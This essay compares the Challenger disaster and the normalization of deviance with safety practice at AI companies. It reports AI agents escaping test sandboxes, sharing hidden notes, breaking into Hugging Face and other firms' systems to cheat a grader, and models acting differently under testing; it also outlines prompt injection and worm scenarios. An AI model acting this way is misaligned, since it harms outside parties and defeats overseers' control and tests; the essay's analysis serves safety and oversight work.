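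Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the salesmanship to the field's name. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer project. By Bender's account, it was already a marketing term that grouped diverse research problems, appealed to funders and kept the proposal's authors apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She adds that people who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. That might help explain why threats are as effective as promises in selling AI. But the name's origin is not evidence of whether a particular system works or is dangerous.

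A warning can serve a company's interests and still be true. It can also hurt the company by inviting regulation and alarming customers. NASA's case differs because its publicity was reassuring, and admitting that the risk was 1 in 100 would have hurt the agency. The charge that warnings are marketing also doesn't fit people who have nothing to sell, or who give something up to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers.

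By late 2026, people warning about AI could also point to events. In *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI's risks a problem for today, "if not a crisis". By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Such incidents are hard to dismiss as a slogan, although they also work as advertising for the models' capabilities. They are much stronger evidence for warnings about hacking than for warnings about extinction.

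Feynman's sentence doesn't favour either side in this dispute. Someone who quotes it at a company or its critics can fairly ask them what result would show they were wrong and who will run the test. But the sentence can't be used to predict the result. Feynman needed counts of failed rockets and hours of engine tests to arrive at "of the order of a percent", and Todd could discover that he had been too cautious only because he had written down 32%.

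## Challenger as a warning to AI companies

Critics of how AI companies make decisions usually cite Challenger without quoting Feynman's sentence. The You On AI Field Guide does quote it, but mainly to make a point about testing AI systems. Most other critics draw on Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalization of deviance, which changes the accusation. Feynman's closing line was aimed at an agency that oversold its product, whereas on Vaughan's theory a company can be honest, follow its own procedures and still drift into disaster.

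### Who uses the case

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) open the chapter on organisational risk in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with Challenger. They use it to show that accidents happen even to organisations with excellent experts and no rival, since the space race had largely faded by 1986. This is only partly right, because although NASA wasn't racing the Soviet Union, it was trying to reach 24 flights a year. Later in the chapter, they blame a culture that put the pace of launches first.

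They think AI is harder to make safe than rockets or reactors, because nuclear engineers work from a well-tested theory and AI developers have no comparable theory. As an example of a small mistake with a large effect, they cite OpenAI researchers who accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used in training while tidying up some code. Overnight, the model learned to write hateful and sexually explicit text instead of helpful text.

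The chapter's closest parallel to the O-rings is a fictional story about an AI company. The chief risk officer warns that the company's safeguards against hackers won't hold for the next model, but is outnumbered and signs off. A hacker then tries to use the model to attack a bank but fails, and the company fixes that one weakness. When the officer objects to the following model, the chief executive replies that last time "it turned out to be fine." The officer resigns, and terrorists later use the new model to steal weapons secrets. The story shows how an AI company could make the same mistake, but it isn't evidence about real companies because it is invented.

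Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the fullest attempt to apply the theory to frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. They compare the labs with NASA before Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In these cases they find commercial or political pressure to keep going, a habit of treating past success as evidence of safety, warnings that never reached people with the power to act, and overseers who had grown too close to the organisations they supervised. They argue that frontier labs have all four problems at once.

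All three comparisons are to cases that ended in an accident, which limits what they can prove. Many organisations presumably live with pressure and odd readings for decades without a disaster that would prompt an investigation. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

### Survival taken as safety

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in "The Normalization of Deviance in AI", an essay that Willison (2025) quotes and recommends. Rehberger's main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, and the model obeys them. Language models don't follow their instructions reliably even without an attacker, but companies increasingly let them take actions that matter. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so people drop the human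 checks. Rehberger says they are confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

This is the reasoning Feynman found in the Flight Readiness Reviews, and it may be even weaker for AI agents. Every launch exposed the O-rings to hot gas, so each safe flight at least tested the joint. An AI agent that has never encountered a prompt injection has had no such test. A thousand days without an incident may only mean that no competent attacker has tried yet.

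Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", used the argument to make a forecast. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted that within a year "we're due a Challenger disaster with respect to coding agent security." Coding agents are AI systems that write and run programs on a user's computer. Willison admitted that he gives them almost complete control of his own machine, and that he relaxes a little more each time they don't wipe it. The worst case he could imagine was a worm, a prompt injection that infects one person's computer and then copies itself into the software packages that person publishes. He also admitted that he predicts a headline-grabbing attack every six months and that it never happens. He repeated the Challenger forecast in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter.

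In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) is the company's account. OpenAI was running an unreleased model, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but could install software through an internal package server. The agents found flaws in that server, used it to reach the internet, and left one another notes on it. They then attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 agents used the server to exchange notes.

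The agents gained nothing by it. Most of them had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they had read the test's public code and believed that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check that.

The weeks before the break-in look more like the Shuttle story. An agent left the first note on 12 May. Later that month, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package server. OpenAI's security staff closed one known hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the board. The company then went back to testing. By 8 July the agents had built a new board, and on 10 July they began using stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after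 Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

Barkett and colleagues cite the incident under false assurance from past success. OpenAI's account fits another of their categories better, the one about warnings that don't reach the right people. NASA's managers knew about the burnt O-rings, discussed them before launches and formally accepted them. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. That is a failure, but it isn't normalization, because people can't get used to something they haven't heard of. (A company also has some reason to prefer this version, since "we didn't know" sounds better than "we knew and carried on".)

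Google's explanation of a separate case comes closer to NASA's reasoning. During a test in May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems. Willison's (2026) running list of such incidents records that Google knew by July but said nothing in public until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google then said that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. NASA officials also counted a flight as a success when the damage stayed small. Google may well have fixed the problem privately, but other companies running similar tests couldn't learn from the incident.

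The Hugging Face break-in only partly fulfils Willison's forecast. It made headlines, and it involved agents with more freedom than their owners realised. But he had predicted a prompt injection attack on coding agents, and in this case the agents carried out the attack themselves, without having been attacked by anyone outside. The damage was also limited. The agents took some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Willison didn't mention Challenger or his forecast in his piece on the break-in, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026).

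His worst case looks more plausible than it did in January. Willison quotes Matthew Green, who points out that the agents left instructions in a shared place and that other agents changed their behaviour after reading them. If the instructions were in e-mails and shared documents instead, personal assistants could pass them on in the same way. Green thinks these are the ingredients of a worm.

The break-in was closer to blow-by, where gas got past the seal but the Shuttle came home, than to the loss of Challenger. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last one people get. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalls that some security experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI". Three Mile Island may be a better match than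 Challenger, since it was frightening and public but killed nobody at the time.

### Standards under pressure

NASA loosened its rule on turbine blades when the blades could no longer meet it. The closest equivalent to such a rule at an AI company is a safety framework, a published promise to add protections or to stop once a model reaches a certain level of danger. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that companies had weakened these promises.

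A company may have good reason to weaken a safety pledge, such as finding that a safeguard was useless or that the first draft promised something nobody knew how to measure. To distinguish such cases from slipping standards, Barkett and colleagues propose comparing each revision of a company's framework with the events of the time. Changes should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and rivals' moves if its standards are slipping.

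They haven't carried out this test, and its results may be hard to interpret. Frontier labs release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitor's launch. The direction of the revisions should be better evidence than their timing. NASA's engineers could have found a good reason for each adjustment to the blade rule, but the adjustments were all in the same direction.

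A company can also leave a rule in place but decline to say whether it has broken it. The top danger level in OpenAI's framework is "critical". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune that on a plain reading the models behind the break-in had reached that level, because they worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown software flaws (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). OpenAI called the incident unprecedented but didn't say directly whether the models had reached the level. The critics could be misreading the framework, but OpenAI could then have settled the matter by explaining why the level didn't apply.

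OpenAI did change course after the break-in, which NASA failed to do after years of burnt seals. By its own account, OpenAI locked away the model responsible, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its controls on internet access. NASA had once reacted in the same way, after the Apollo 1 fire. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post, describes how NASA halted the Moon programme and redesigned the spacecraft even though it was racing the Soviet Union. Stopping is therefore possible even under pressure to keep going. The post also says that the Soviets kept cutting corners and "never reached the moon". In fact, they landed several probes there, and one comparison between two programmes can't show that the pause decided who put people on the surface.

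David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Robinson had seen the process from the inside, so his opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's. But readers can't check descriptions like "broken" or "slows down when needed." Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, so afterwards anyone could compare their advice with the temperature on the morning of the launch. Barkett and colleagues want companies to record safety objections and answer them in writing, which would leave the same kind of evidence. They also suggest collecting accounts from people who have left frontier labs. Those people are a biased sample, though, because employees who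 think the culture is fine tend to stay and say nothing.

### Who does the checking

Feynman admired the Shuttle's software testers because they were a separate group that tried to make the program fail. Barkett and colleagues complain that frontier labs usually write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. They compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on behalf of the aviation regulator.

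OpenAI did let outsiders examine the Hugging Face break-in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

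That was more access than the public usually gets, but far less than investigators get after an air crash. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes independently of both the regulator and the airlines. METR also wants more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry, including into whether particular training runs had taught the model to misbehave, could take weeks or months.

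METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of an outside check. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI development was speeding up. Anthropic had given METR internal data for a related assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

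The reason is fair if faster competitors would make everyone less safe. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details are presumably commercially valuable. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more, and they have to trust METR's summary of evidence they can't see. Still, an outside group examined the company's data and publicly contradicted the company, which is more outside scrutiny than NASA's management faced before the accident.

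An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law of its kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, cites Vaughan's book on Challenger.

Annual audits are suited to catching slow drift, such as a standard that slips a little with every model. They are less suited to events like those at OpenAI, where only 59 days passed between the first note on the package server and the use of Hugging Face's stolen credentials. An auditor who visited every April would have missed all of it. A good auditor might still have helped by asking beforehand what happens when one team sees an agent do something strange, and who has to be told.

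### Where the comparison weakens

Feynman could start from a long record of rocket flights and failures. AI has no such record, and the existing figures can't be combined. Willison's list includes two. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had got into real organisations' systems or tried to, or about 1 in 23,500. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two of its challenges, or about 1 in 6. The institute had given its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's had it only by mistake. Because the rate changes this much with the set-up, it is a poor guide to next year's models and can't be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

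Warnings are also harder to recognise in AI. An engineer can measure how much of an O-ring has burned away, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a danger sign or just a mistake. Barkett and colleagues admit this, but say it should increase concern because people can't correct problems they don't see. This makes their theory hard to disprove. They can't count both visible warnings and a lack of them as evidence of drift. They are more careful elsewhere, accepting that they have no "smoking gun" and that the same facts would fit companies learning under difficult conditions.

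Experts also disagree about what an AI accident would be, whereas everybody at NASA knew they had to avoid losing the Shuttle. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) begin with Feynman's O-ring demonstration (which they wrongly place before Congress) and draw on Vaughan, as writers worried about human extinction do. But they reject talk of a disaster caused by some future AI, which they think distracts people from the harm existing systems do.

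The main example Kroll and colleagues give is a program that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used past medical spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had been looking out for bias and still missed it. Kroll and colleagues conclude from Challenger that safety is a property of the whole system of people, incentives and machines, so a model can pass every test and still do harm. Hendrycks and his co-authors draw a similar lesson about organisations and apply it to extinction, but the Challenger disaster can't establish which group is worried about the right danger.

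The comparison is weakest on candour. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while the heads of some frontier labs say openly that their work could go very badly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that these lab leaders want governments and rivals to impose limits on everyone. It quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes.

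Barkett and colleagues answer that knowing about a risk doesn't stop an organisation from drifting if the pressures stay the same. They may be right, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to check. But their claim describes a different problem from NASA's. NASA could have grounded the Shuttle on its own authority, and its managers didn't because they thought it was safe enough to fly. A lab leader who thinks the race is dangerous but expects a rival to carry on needs an agreement with that rival more than greater honesty in estimating the risk.

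Another difference is that a model, unlike an O-ring, may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. It can therefore fool its evaluators even if nature cannot be fooled.
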